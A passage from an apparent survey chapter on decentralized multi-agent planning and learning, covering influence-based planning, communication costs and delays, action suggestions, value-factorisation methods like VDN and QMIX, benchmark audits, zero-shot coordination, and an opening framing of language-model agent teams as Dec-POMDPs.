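Congeduti and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict the influence. They simulate the whole system, record what happens at the boundary after each local history, and fit the network to these records. The agent then plans in the small model using the predicted probabilities.

If the local state is fully observable, the agent's loss compared with a true best response is at most

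2h² × |R| × maxₜ,D ‖I(· | D) − Î(· | D)‖₁

where h is the horizon, |R| is the largest absolute reward for one step and Î is the predicted influence. The last term adds up the errors in the probabilities and takes the worst case over all steps and local histories.

Suppose the true chance that a neighbour helps is 0.70 and the network predicts 0.71. The predicted chance of no help is also off by 0.01, so the total error is 0.02. If no prediction is worse than this and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the loss over ten steps is at most 4 points, out of a possible range of 20. Over fifty steps the bound is 100 points, which is the entire possible range, so the bound is uninformative.

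Checking the worst case is also impractical, because it requires knowing the true influence after every possible history. Congeduti and colleagues prove a version that uses samples, but it needs many for each history. Training usually minimises the average error, so a network can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about a rare history.

In experiments with a rover, four traffic junctions and two firefighters, policies generally improved as the prediction error fell. The rover's policy was close to optimal after about six passes through the training data. These tests are small, but they suggest that the average error is a useful guide to policy quality even where the formal bound is too loose.

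### Planning as the agents go

When agents share their observations, a planner can choose each joint action when it is needed instead of preparing a complete policy in advance. A Monte Carlo planner samples states that fit what the team has observed, simulates different joint actions from those states and averages the total reward that follows each action. This becomes difficult with many agents. The ten-agent firefighting problem in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (Amato and Oliehoek, 2014) has 59,049 joint actions, and an ordinary planner has to try each of them several times.

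Amato and Oliehoek instead keep separate averages for each pair of neighbouring agents. Ten agents in a line form nine pairs with nine joint actions each, so there are only 81 averages for each joint history. Every simulation updates nine of them. Variable elimination then finds the joint action whose averages have the highest sum. Another version also keeps a separate history for each pair, so the planner is more likely to have already simulated the history the agents actually experience.

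These averages are approximate because a pair's average includes rewards that depend on what the other agents happened to do in the simulations, which can bias the choice when pairs overlap. Separate histories can also lose important information. In a sensor problem, the histories left out the target's earlier position, and the planner settled on a poor solution. With ten firefighters, ordinary Monte Carlo planning did only slightly better than random actions, while both factored versions did much better. But with four firefighters and enough simulations, the ordinary planner did best.

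In *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs*, Galesloot, Simão and colleagues (2023) planned for 64 firefighters instead of 10, and for six robots instead of two in a problem that involves exploring a grid and sampling rocks. The main additional problem was tracking the state. An ordinary Monte Carlo planner keeps a simulated state only if the simulation produced exactly the joint observation that the agents received. Sixty-four agents with two possible observations each have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ joint observations, so usually no simulated state would survive. Galesloot and colleagues keep the simulated states and weight them by how well each one fits the observations. In some versions, each pair of agents also has its own set of weighted states, based only on that pair's observations.

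The robots in the rock problem move, so no fixed graph describes who needs to coordinate with whom. Linking them in an arbitrary line or in pairs still helped when there were many robots. Among the maximisation methods, variable elimination did best with the moving robots, but max-plus earned much more reward in firefighting. The firefighting result is odd because the firefighters' graph is a line, where both methods should find the same maximum if max-plus runs long enough.

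All of these planners assume that the agents share every observation instantly and without errors. The 64 firefighters are therefore an MPOMDP team, and their results don't show what 64 agents with private observations could achieve. The results aren't an upper bound for such agents either, because the planner doesn't reliably find the best joint action.

### Counting policies

Locality does not help when every agent affects every other, as in a tiger problem with many listeners. But the agents in such a team may be interchangeable, so that only the number choosing each action matters. With twelve agents and two actions, for example, a model can use one entry to replace the 495 combinations in which eight agents choose the first action and four choose the second.

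Counting actions and observations makes the model smaller, but it doesn't necessarily make planning easier. In an earlier approach, a policy specified how many agents should take each action for every combination of observation counts. Adding agents increased both the number of combinations and the number of possible responses to each, so the number of policies grew rapidly.

Karabulut and Braun's policy counting avoids this because each agent keeps an ordinary local policy that reacts only to its own observations. With two actions, two observations and two steps, twelve agents have about 69 billion joint policies but only 50,388 different counts of how many agents follow each local policy. A third step raises the number of counts to about 7 × 10¹⁶.

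To decide whether it can discard a policy tree, one version of dynamic programming has to consider only how many of the other agents follow each remaining tree, not every assignment of trees to agents. It produces the same result as ordinary dynamic programming, so no value is lost.

The agents within each group have to be interchangeable. Neighbours in the firefighting graph aren't, because they can reach different houses. Karabulut and Braun prove that the method is correct but report no experiments.

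## What does communication buy, and what does losing it cost?

The planners that coordinated 64 firefighters assumed that every agent immediately learns what all the others see. The tiger problem is small enough to calculate how much this sharing improves the agents' performance.

In the three-step version, both agents listen twice and then act. If each acts on its own sounds, the team can earn at most 5.19. If they pool their sounds before the last step, they have four to go by. Both then open the door opposite the majority, or listen again if there is a tie. Each sound is correct with probability 0.85, so the majority is right with probability 0.8905 and wrong with probability 0.0120, and a tie has probability 0.0975. The last step is worth

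0.8905 × 20 − 0.0120 × 50 − 0.0975 × 2 = 17.02

and subtracting 4 for the listening leaves 13.02. Pooling after the first step as well would add nothing, because listening twice is still the best plan. The difference of about 7.8 is therefore the most that any communication could be worth here.

| What the agents have heard | Probability | Reward alone | Reward pooled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
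| Both heard two correct sounds | 0.5220 | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| One heard two correct, the other one of each | 0.3685 | +9 | +20 | 4.05 |
| Both heard one of each | 0.0650 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| One heard two correct, the other two wrong | 0.0325 | −100 | −2 | 3.19 |
| One heard two wrong, the other one of each | 0.0115 | −101 | −50 | 0.59 |
| Both heard two wrong | 0.0005 | −50 | −50 | 0 |

More than half of the gain comes from the second row, where neither agent would have made a mistake, but one wouldn't have known to join in.

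### Paying for messages

Free, instant and complete information sharing turns the problem into a POMDP. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2026) point out in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* that this lowers the complexity from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. Real messages use bandwidth and energy, and may reveal information to competitors. Goldman and Zilberstein therefore study the Dec-POMDP with communication, or Dec-POMDP-Com, which adds a set of possible messages and a penalty for sending each one, with no penalty for silence. After acting and observing, each agent decides what to send, so its policy has one rule for actions and another for messages.

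Suppose the tiger agents can exchange all their sounds before the last step, which deducts 9 from the team's reward once if either agent asks. Always exchanging is worth 13.02 − 9 = 4.02, less than the 5.19 for never exchanging. If each agent asks only when its own two sounds disagree, the team incurs the deduction with probability 0.445 and avoids every loss in the table except the one where the agents open different doors. That policy is worth 9.83 − 4.00 = 5.82, more than either alternative. Each agent can also infer from its partner's silence that the partner heard two matching sounds.

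Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if the agents' combined observations reveal the state and all messages carry the same penalty, sending the latest observation works as well as using any other language. This no longer holds when penalties differ, because a robot might do better to send one coordinate at a low penalty than both at a higher one.

Letting agents send messages at a penalty doesn't make the worst case any easier. A method that worked for every penalty would also have to work when the penalty is too high for messages to be worth sending, which is the original problem. Adding messages doesn't make the worst case harder either, since they can be written as ordinary actions and observations. Goldman and Zilberstein analysed only exchanges that reveal the full state and left partial messages to later work. The same argument applies to partial messages, because a message that conveys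 nothing is an extreme case of one.

### Actions as messages

Agents can also communicate without a channel if one can observe the effects of another's actions. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen used a problem with two controllers, each acting once, to show how much this can matter.

A number x₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller sees it exactly and shifts it by u₁ to x₁ = x₀ + u₁, at a cost of 0.04u₁². The second controller sees x₁ only through noise with standard deviation 1 and makes a guess u₂ of its value, at a cost of (x₁ − u₂)². The system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the randomness is Gaussian. In such problems, a linear rule is always optimal for a single controller who remembers everything.

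With two controllers, the best pair of linear rules gives an average loss of 0.96. The loss is also 0.96 if the first controller does nothing and the second has to guess x₀ from a noisy reading. If the first removes x₀ entirely, the second has nothing to guess, but the shift alone gives a loss of 1.00.

A nonlinear rule does much better. The first controller moves every positive number to +5 and every negative number to −5. The second then only has to tell +5 from −5, and the noise is almost never large enough to make it mistake one for the other. The average squared shift is about 10.1, so the total cost is 0.40. Researchers have since found rules with more steps that reduce the total cost to about 0.17.

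The first controller's move changes the state and also reveals it to the other controller. A planner that considers only the change in state will miss the best rules. Removing the message channel doesn't guarantee that agents stop communicating.

### A coordinator that exists only on paper

Most teams share some information but not all of it. Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis showed in 2013 how to plan for such teams with the common-information approach. Tang, Nayyar and Jain (2023), in *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach*, describe it as follows:

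1. Split what each agent knows into a common part, which all the agents know, and a private part.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the common part.
3. At each step, the coordinator gives every agent a prescription, which is a rule from the agent's private information to an action.
4. Each agent applies its prescription to its own private information.

The coordinator is a single decision-maker whose hidden state consists of the real state and every agent's private information, so its problem is a POMDP. No one has to run the coordinator while the agents act, because each agent has the common information and can compute the same prescriptions itself.

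If the agents share everything, a prescription is just an action and the coordinator solves a multiagent POMDP (MPOMDP). If they share nothing, the coordinator receives no observations and its belief is the occupancy state from exact planning.

The difficulty is the number of prescriptions, which are rules that assign an action to each possible value of an agent's private information. Tang and colleagues considered a tiger problem in which each agent learns its partner's actions and sounds one step late. An agent's private information is its latest action and sound, which can take seven values, including the empty one at the start. With three actions, each agent has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible prescriptions, so there are 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969 pairs at every step. Tang and colleagues' algorithm chooses one agent's prescription at a time. When it improves its lower bound, it can pick the best action for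 each private value separately, so it compares 7 × 3 = 21 options instead of 2,187 for each candidate continuation. Improving the upper bound is harder and can still take exponential time in the worst case.

### Late news and one-way news

For an endless tiger problem in which each step's reward counts 10% less than the one before, Tang and colleagues found a policy within 0.01 of the best in 56 seconds. Its value can be compared with results that Asmar and Kochenderfer report for the same discount:

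| What the agents learn from each other | Value |
|---|---|
| Nothing (best policy known) | 13.5 |
| Everything, one step late | 32.8 |
| Everything at once | 59.5 |

A one-step delay loses more than half of the value that instant sharing could add. A simple rule achieves the 32.8. Both agents listen until they learn that they heard the same side at the same step, then open the other door together, ignoring anything they heard after that step. With instant sharing, they could open the door one step earlier.

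Longer delays leave more information private, so there are more prescriptions to consider. A delay as long as the whole task is the same as no communication.

Communication can also be one-way. Suppose that in the three-step tiger problem, agent 1 tells agent 2 which two sounds it heard before the last step, but hears nothing back. Agent 1 still opens a door only if its own sounds match. When it does, agent 2 opens the same door, even if both of its own sounds contradict agent 1's, because leaving agent 1 to open the door alone would be worse on average. When agent 1 listens instead, agent 2 opens a door only if its own sounds match. This policy is worth 10.27, so one-way communication provides about 65% of the gain from full sharing.

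*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extends one-way sharing to a chain of agents in which each knows everything the agent below it has seen and done. One of its examples is a line of self-driving vehicles, each passing its data to the one behind.

This structure makes planning much easier because agent 2 knows agent 1's history and can predict its action, so the planner can choose agent 2's reply to each situation separately. The planner can also make each of agent 1's choices separately, because agent 2 always knows which of them applies. At the last step of the tiger problem, the planner makes 144 comparisons instead of considering 6,561 pairs of rules. Peralez and colleagues prove that this works for any number of agents in the chain and reduces the time for such a step exponentially without losing value.

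### Links that come and go

In the models so far, the agents' actions don't affect whether they can communicate later. But a drone behind a hill or a ship near a jammer may be able to restore its link by moving. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* introduces the semi-decentralized POMDP (SDec-POMDP) for such cases, in which the chance of contact can depend on the state and the agents' actions. Agents in contact put their histories on a shared blackboard and act on a joint policy, while the others follow their local policies until contact returns.

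The SDec-POMDP becomes an ordinary Dec-POMDP when agents are never in contact and an MPOMDP when they always are, so planning is still NEXP-complete. The paper also calls the SDec-POMDP and the MPOMDP equivalent, but an efficient translation is very unlikely to exist, as with the Dec-POMDP.

The paper's exact algorithm, RS-SDA∗, extends the small-step search of RS-MAA∗. It chooses a joint action for each joint history when the agents are in contact, and otherwise chooses one agent's action after one local history, as RS-MAA∗ does. Agents in contact have a joint belief, so RS-SDA∗ can calculate the value of those situations by working backwards and merge all joint histories that lead to the same belief. Its upper bound is the average of a value with contact and a value without, weighted by the probability of each.

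These are the results for two agents:

| Problem | When the agents have contact | Steps | No contact | Some contact | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 75% of the time, if both listen | 8 | 12.22 | 27.22 | 47.72 |
| Three burning houses | At the same house | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing | On marked squares | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars rovers | Near unfinished drill sites | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
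| Mars rovers | Near unfinished survey sites | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation | One has arrived, the other is a cell away | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

How much communication helps depends heavily on where agents can talk. In the Mars rover problem, the rovers have to drill together but can survey alone. Contact near the drill sites gives them almost all the benefit of full sharing, while contact near the survey sites gives them no benefit over a six-step horizon. Contact can also speed up planning. Planning ten steps of the tiger problem took 271 seconds without any contact and less than a second with it.

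The tiger result for partial contact looks too low, however. Under one simple policy, both agents listen, then open the door opposite the sound if the link works and their two new sounds match. Otherwise they discard what they heard and start again. If both can tell whether the link worked, this policy is worth 36.50 over eight steps under the published rules, well above the supposed optimum of 27.22. (The calculation uses a hearing accuracy of 0.85. The rules state 0.75, but the values without contact match the usual 0.85.) The result is possibly too low because RS-SDA∗ chooses actions from observations alone. When links fail at random, past observations no longer show what the agents did, so agents following such a policy may not know whether a door has been opened.

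In the evacuation test, an aircraft and a ship have to collect a patient from one island on a 4 × 4 grid and take the patient to a hospital on another. At each step, a vehicle can wait, advance or attempt the handover. An advance succeeds with probability 0.95 for the aircraft and 0.85 for the ship. Each vehicle observes only whether it has reached its current destination. The reward is 5 for a joint pickup and 12 for a joint delivery, with a penalty of 6 for attempting either alone and 0.3 for each step.

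A vehicle that arrives first has to guess when its partner will get there. At the patient's island, the two have contact only while the aircraft is waiting there and the ship is at one specific neighbouring cell. At the hospital, either vehicle may be the one waiting. Losing contact can be good news, because if the ship was one cell away and the aircraft has just lost contact with it, the ship must have arrived.

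Full sharing hardly helps over four to six steps. At seven steps it doubles the team's reward, and brief contacts provide 92% of that gain. At eight steps, RS-SDA∗ ran out of memory.

### Sending a suggestion instead of the evidence

In the one-way tiger example, agent 2 would have done just as well if agent 1 had announced its next action instead of the sounds it heard. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems similarly send advisories such as "do not descend" instead of sharing all their observations.

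Asmar and Kochenderfer turn this into a general method called Multiagent Control via Action Suggestions, or MCAS. Before the agents start, a planner computes a policy for each of them as if it commanded the whole team but had only its own observations. It also computes a joint policy for a team that shares everything. At each step:

1. Every agent suggests the joint action that its own policy recommends.
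2. A coordinating agent keeps a list of beliefs that each partner might hold, and discards those that would have led to a different suggestion.
3. It combines its own belief with the remaining ones and picks the combination that the most possible histories lead to.
4. It looks up the best joint action for that combined belief, and everyone carries it out.

If two agents in the tiger problem make their suggestions just before the last step, the suggestions reveal everything that matters. An agent that suggests "open the right door" has heard two left sounds, and one that suggests "listen" has heard one left and one right.

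To combine beliefs, MCAS multiplies the agents' probabilities for each state and rescales them. This is exact if the evidence is independent and the agents started with no preference between the states. Otherwise it counts their shared starting belief more than once. Two agents who both begin 90% sure, and have learned nothing since, would end up 98.8% sure.

The results below are averages over 2,000 runs of 50 steps, with later rewards discounted:

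| Problem, two agents | Full sharing | Suggestions | One agent commands from its own view | Best known without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 59.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 | 13.5 |
| Broadcast channel | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Mars rovers | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.4 | 26.9 |
| Mars rovers, unknown start | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 | – |
| Meeting on 27 squares | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | – |

Suggestions do nearly as well as full sharing in the standard problems, including a tiger problem with four agents. They do worse when many different beliefs lead to the same suggestion. In another version, the agents send the number identifying which part of their policy recommended the action, which reveals more about their beliefs. That version scores 23.9 on the Mars rover problem and 2.0 on the problem with 27 squares.

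Suggesting a joint action doesn't necessarily take a shorter message than reporting an observation. In the tiger problem, an agent hears one of two sounds but chooses its suggestion from nine joint actions. Joint actions also outnumber an agent's possible observations in the box-pushing and Mars problems. The method makes more sense for teams that include people, who find it easier to suggest an action than to describe everything they have seen. But it assumes that messages are free and always arrive, that each agent knows how the others choose their suggestions, and that everyone follows the final decision.

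Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested agents that each planned as if in command of the team and then ignored all messages. In the Mars rover problem, the team earned 26.0, slightly less than the 26.9 earned by the best known policy designed for no communication. In the tiger problem, it earned −68.1, far below the 13.5 that a team can earn by planning to act without messages, and worse than the −19.9 for never opening a door.

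## Can agents learn to coordinate instead?

The planners described so far need the task's probabilities and rewards, or at least a simulator that can be started from any state. When neither is available, agents can learn by trial and error, which only requires running the task many times and recording the team's reward.

A common method is Q-learning. An agent estimates Q(τ, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a after local history τ. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward the team has just earned plus its highest estimate for the next step. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. There are too many histories to list, so a neural network computes the estimates.

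Most research on teams of agents that learn to coordinate uses centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the training program has access to the environment's state and every agent's observations and actions, and it uses this information to evaluate the actions. The network that chooses an agent's actions receives only that agent's local history, so each agent can act on its own after training.

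### Learning alone

In the simplest approach, each agent runs its own Q-learning without a central trainer and treats its partners as part of the environment. This scales well because no agent has to learn a value for every combination of the agents' actions. But the proof that Q-learning converges assumes a fixed environment, and here each agent's environment changes whenever a partner learns.

The payoff table that trapped JESP (8 if both agents pick their first action, −12 if only one does, 0 otherwise) also traps these learners. Early on, the partner explores at random, so the agent's first action averages −5.33 against −4 for the others, and the agent starts to avoid it. Its partner does the same, which lowers the first action's average further. Once the partner picks its own first action only 10% of the time, the agent's first action averages −10 and the others average −1.2.

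Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as an agent being punished for its partners' failure to coordinate. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) gives the example of two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. Attacking together would succeed, but early on each hunter mostly attacks alone and gets injured, so both learn not to attack.

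### Adding up local values

Value decomposition networks (VDN) train the agents together by assuming that the team's value is a sum:

Q_tot(τ, a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ)

Training fits the sum of the agents' individual terms to the team's reward. Each agent then maximises its own term, and together these choices maximise the sum. For twenty agents with three actions each, this takes 60 comparisons instead of 3.5 billion.

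This doesn't prevent overgeneralisation. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) derives the best additive fit when agents explore independently and each can tell what state it is in. In that fit, an action's local value is its average over whatever the partners did, minus a baseline that is the same for all the agent's actions. In the payoff table, VDN therefore compares the same −5.33 and −4 as an agent learning alone.

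Wang and colleagues also found a task with two agents and two states where the estimates grow without limit if the data come from random behaviour. If the agents mostly follow their current estimates, at least one stable set of estimates gives the best policy, but learning may not reach it if it starts far away.

### Mixing local values

QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network that can also use the full state during training. The network's weights can't be negative, so raising an agent's local value never lowers the team's value. Each agent can therefore still maximise its own local value separately. QMIX can also represent team values that a sum can't, such as a reward of 10 that the team earns only if both agents press a button.

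It can't represent the payoff table, because the first action is an agent's best choice if the partner picks its own first action and its worst choice otherwise. QMIX needs a single ranking that holds whatever the partner does. *QMIX* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges this limit. *QTRAN* (2019) trained it on the table with 20,000 steps of random exploration:

| Joint action | True reward | Best additive fit | Learned by QMIX |
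|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick the first action | 8 | −6.22 | −8.08 |
| Only one does | −12 | −4.89 | −8.08 |
| Neither does | 0 | −3.56 | About 0 |

The single ranking is only part of the explanation, however. A mixing function could assign 8 to the best joint action and −6 to every other, which would get most of the table wrong but still lead the agents to choose correctly. Under purely random exploration, this fits slightly better than the function QMIX found, with a total squared error of 288 instead of 320. But the best fit depends on how often the agents try each action. Once each picks its first action less than about 32% of the time, QMIX's fit, which leads them away from the 8, becomes the better one.

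An early preference can therefore reinforce itself. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a joint action a stable point if the estimates learned while the agents favour it lead them to choose it again. They found that several successors of QMIX still have stable points at poor joint actions, or can lose the best joint action after finding it. In one test, eight predators chased prey that took at least two of them to catch. All the methods did well without a penalty for attacking alone, but with a penalty of 5, the existing methods learned not to attack at all and earned about 0.

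Their own method learns in rounds. Suppose the agents first settle on a joint action worth 0. The next round counts anything worse than that action as zero, so the agents train only on improvements. In the payoff table, the best cell is still worth 8 and the others are now worth 0, so the first action averages 2.67 against a random partner. With idealised learning, every round improves on the last until the team finds the best joint action. The method kept working in the predator test with the penalty of 5. But it requires more than acting on local histories, because each agent has to know the whole team's choice from the previous round, and a network that estimates the value of joint actions determines when to stop.

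Other methods remove QMIX's restriction. QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value and trains the local values to agree with it about the best joint action, which recovers the 8. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that newer methods often outperform QTRAN on other tasks. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, let the mixing weights be negative. On a version of the table with 12 in place of 8, their agents learned every entry correctly while mostly following their current estimates. Hu and colleagues also claim to prove that learning escapes any perfect fit that leads agents to the wrong action, because such a fit is an unstable saddle point. The proof can't be right as stated, because the training error is an average of squares, so a perfect fit has the lowest possible error and is a minimum.

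Wang and colleagues prove that idealised learning converges to the best policy if the method can represent every joint value the agents could maximise separately, the data cover all joint actions, and each agent's own observation reveals the full state. The last condition removes most of the difficulty of a Dec-POMDP, so the guarantee is limited even for a method this expressive.

### A shared critic

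Multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO) adjusts the agents' policies directly. Each agent has a network that turns its local history into a probability for each action. During training, a shared critic with access to every agent's information predicts the team's future reward. The agents' latest actions become more likely if the result is better than predicted and less likely if it is worse. MAPPO limits the size of each update to keep training steady.

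The critic never chooses actions, so it doesn't need to split into local parts, and the agents can learn any set of randomised local policies. But MAPPO isn't guaranteed to find the best joint policy, and it has the same problem with the payoff table. If both agents start by choosing actions at random, an accurate critic predicts −4.44. The first action averages 0.89 below that and the others average 0.44 above it, so the first updates make the first action less likely.

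*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) tests these methods on the similar Climb Game. The best joint action earns 11, a mismatch can lose 30, and safer choices earn 5 to 7. Two learners that each chose the joint action as a single controller consistently found the best one. MAPPO did not, VDN never earned more than 6, and QMIX found it only in a few unusual runs. Agents have nothing to observe in this game, so missing information can't explain these results.

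### What the benchmarks test

Learned teams score well on many popular benchmarks, but this may not mean that learning has overcome the difficulty described by the worst-case theory. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined whether 37 benchmark scenarios contain the features that make Dec-POMDPs hard. They used MAPPO and IPPO, an independent version in which each agent has its own critic. For each method, they compared agents with memory to agents that reacted only to the current observation, training each kind ten times.

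Memory counted as useful if it significantly raised the reward and the agents' actions depended on their histories. Three other measures use mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z:

- Private information flow is I(i's history and current observation; j's action | j's history and current observation). It asks whether what agent i knows helps predict agent j's action beyond what j knows.
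- Same-step coupling is I(i's action; j's action | both current observations).
- Directed action information is the average over all steps of I(i's past; j's action | j's past). It measures how far one agent's earlier behaviour predicts what the other does next.

Tessera and colleagues estimated each measure from the agents' behaviour, then again after shuffling each agent's actions within an episode. They counted a property as present if the original value was higher than the shuffled value for any agent under any training method.

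| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple movement tasks) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX (combat), original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, redesigned maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (several agents control one robot body) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
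| Overcooked (kitchen game) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2, with hidden information | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory raised the reward in only 16 scenarios, or 43%. The five original Overcooked kitchens hide nothing from the agents, so memory could hardly help there, but excluding them raises the share only to half. The figure describes these learners, not necessarily the best possible policies. Hanabi players can't see their own cards and have to remember hints, so memory probably brought no benefit there because the agents failed to use it.

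The MPE tasks show what the benchmarks could test. In one, a speaker that can't move sees which landmark is the goal, and a listener that can't see the goal has to go there, guided only by messages sent through a narrow channel. This task had the highest directed action information of the three that Tessera and colleagues studied closely, and memory helped most there.

According to the paper's summary, coordination frequently relies on "brittle, synchronous action coupling" instead of robust influence over time. The counts don't fully support this. Same-step coupling appeared in 24 scenarios and directed action information in 30, including ten with no same-step coupling. The audit also never paired agents with new partners, so it didn't measure whether the coupling was brittle.

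A deeper problem with private information flow is that its true value is always zero when agents act alone. Each agent chooses its action from its own history and perhaps some private randomness, so once that whole history is known, a partner's history can't improve the prediction. Positive results must come from incomplete summaries of the histories or from estimation error. The measure may still pick up something useful, since positive results rose from one kitchen in five to nine in eleven when hidden information was added to Overcooked. Directed action information doesn't have this problem, because it leaves out the agent's current observation, through which a partner's past can affect the agent's action.

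The comparison of rewards doesn't depend on these estimates, and it is enough to undercut the claim about worst-case theory. The hardness proofs rely on policies that need a separate entry for each of exponentially many histories. If agents without memory do just as well in a scenario as agents with it, a high score there is no evidence that learning can find such policies. But a scenario that needs no memory isn't necessarily easy, since the payoff table needs none and most of these methods still fail on it.

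### The price of decentralization

Bhustali and colleagues measured how much worse learned teams do than a nearly optimal central policy, using a maintenance problem small enough for a planner to find one. Four agents each look after one component, which may be undamaged, badly damaged or failed. At each step, an agent can do nothing, inspect its component or repair it. Inspections are sometimes wrong. Repairs cost 30 to 90, inspections cost 3 to 8, sending out a crew costs another 4, and failure of the whole system costs 750. Costs are discounted by 20% per step.

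The system works as long as k of its four components do. The table shows how much more the best of ten training runs cost than the central policy:

| Working components needed | Central policy's cost | VDN | QMIX | MAPPO | Average of seven methods | Best simple maintenance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 747.54 | −0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 22% |
| 3 | 303.93 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 18% |
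| 2 | 138.59 | 7.5% | 4.1% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 15% |
| 1 | 50.41 | 15.4% | 12.5% | 7.4% | 10.3% | 39% |

Learning beat the simple rules in every case, but its losses grew with the number of spare components. When every component has to work, each agent should maintain its own component whatever the others do, but when there are spares, an agent should save its money if a partner is already doing the work.

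Suppose two components have failed, each repair costs 30 and a system failure costs 240. If its partner repairs half the time, an agent does better by 90 on average if it repairs than if it does nothing, whether the system needs one working component or both. VDN therefore has both agents repair in either case, which is right if the system needs both components but wastes 30 if it needs only one.

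Some of the loss comes from failures of learning rather than from decentralization. One of the seven methods gave every agent all the information and still lost 6.8% in the most redundant system. With full information, each agent could work out the same joint plan, so this loss is entirely a failure of learning. Learners that acted as a single controller, choosing all the agents' actions together, came within 1% of the central policy.

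The table also understates the learned teams' typical losses because it uses their best runs. MAPPO's ten runs in the most redundant system cost between 7% and 30% more than the central policy, and two runs of an independent method cost more than four times as much. The true losses could be even larger, because the planner ran out of time before proving that its central policy was optimal.

### Working with strangers

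A shared-critic method similar to MAPPO produced the cheapest decentralized policy for the most redundant system. Two agents let their components fail. The other two never inspect, and each repairs its component every five steps, one starting at step 4 and the other at step 7. Their staggered schedule works even though neither sees what the other does, because they learned it together.

Such a schedule is a convention, an arbitrary way of acting that works only if the partners follow it too. Training rewards agents for working well with the partners they train with, so separate training runs can produce different but equally good conventions. Agents from different runs may then fail to coordinate, even though each performs very well with its own team.

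Suppose two robots earn 10 for meeting at the same tree out of ten identical ones, or 8 for meeting at the only fountain. Robots that train together can settle on a tree and always earn 10, but that score doesn't show how well they would coordinate with robots from other training runs. If two robots from different runs have each settled on a tree at random, they meet one time in ten and earn 1 on average. They would earn 8 by going to the fountain, which both can identify without having trained together.

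Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with new partners without practice. One approach discourages agents from forming arbitrary conventions during training. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) also give agents something to coordinate on. Their method, MATE, trains agents to direct their visual attention to the same prominent objects, much as people can coordinate by looking at the same thing. MATE consistently improved results with new partners, and did so by more than discouraging arbitrary conventions alone.

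Agents can also adapt to a stranger's convention. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups possible partners by behaviour and trains a best response to each group. During play, the agent infers its partner's group and switches to the matching response. In Overcooked, this worked significantly better with new partners than using one fixed response for everyone. But the paper has no theory of when the method will generalise, and it warns that the agent may confuse different strategies if it describes behaviour with concepts that are too coarse. The agent also has to watch its partner before it can adapt, so the method can't help two robots that get only one chance to choose the same tree.

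## How well do language-model agents with partial views coordinate?

Teams of language-model agents usually start a task without having practised it together. Someone writes each agent a prompt, and the agents have to coordinate using general knowledge and whatever messages they can exchange. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the commands in its output, such as opening a file or messaging another agent, and feeds the results back to it.

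### Language models in a Dec-POMDP

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a team as a Dec-POMDP. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, give a fuller version, in which the parts correspond as follows:

| Dec-POMDP | Team of language models |
|---|---|
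| State | Files, tools and other systems, plus whatever the users know and want |
| Observation | A prompt, including tool results and messages received |
| Local history | Earlier prompts and responses, as far as they fit in the context window |
| Action | A complete response, including tool calls and messages |
| Local policy | The probabilities the model gives to its possible responses |
| Reward | A score for the joint result, from fixed rules or a trained model |
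| Horizon | The maximum number of turns |

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. An agent whose history exceeds the window has to drop or summarise part of that history, so its memory is limited, like that of the finite-state controllers and the policies that use only recent observations.

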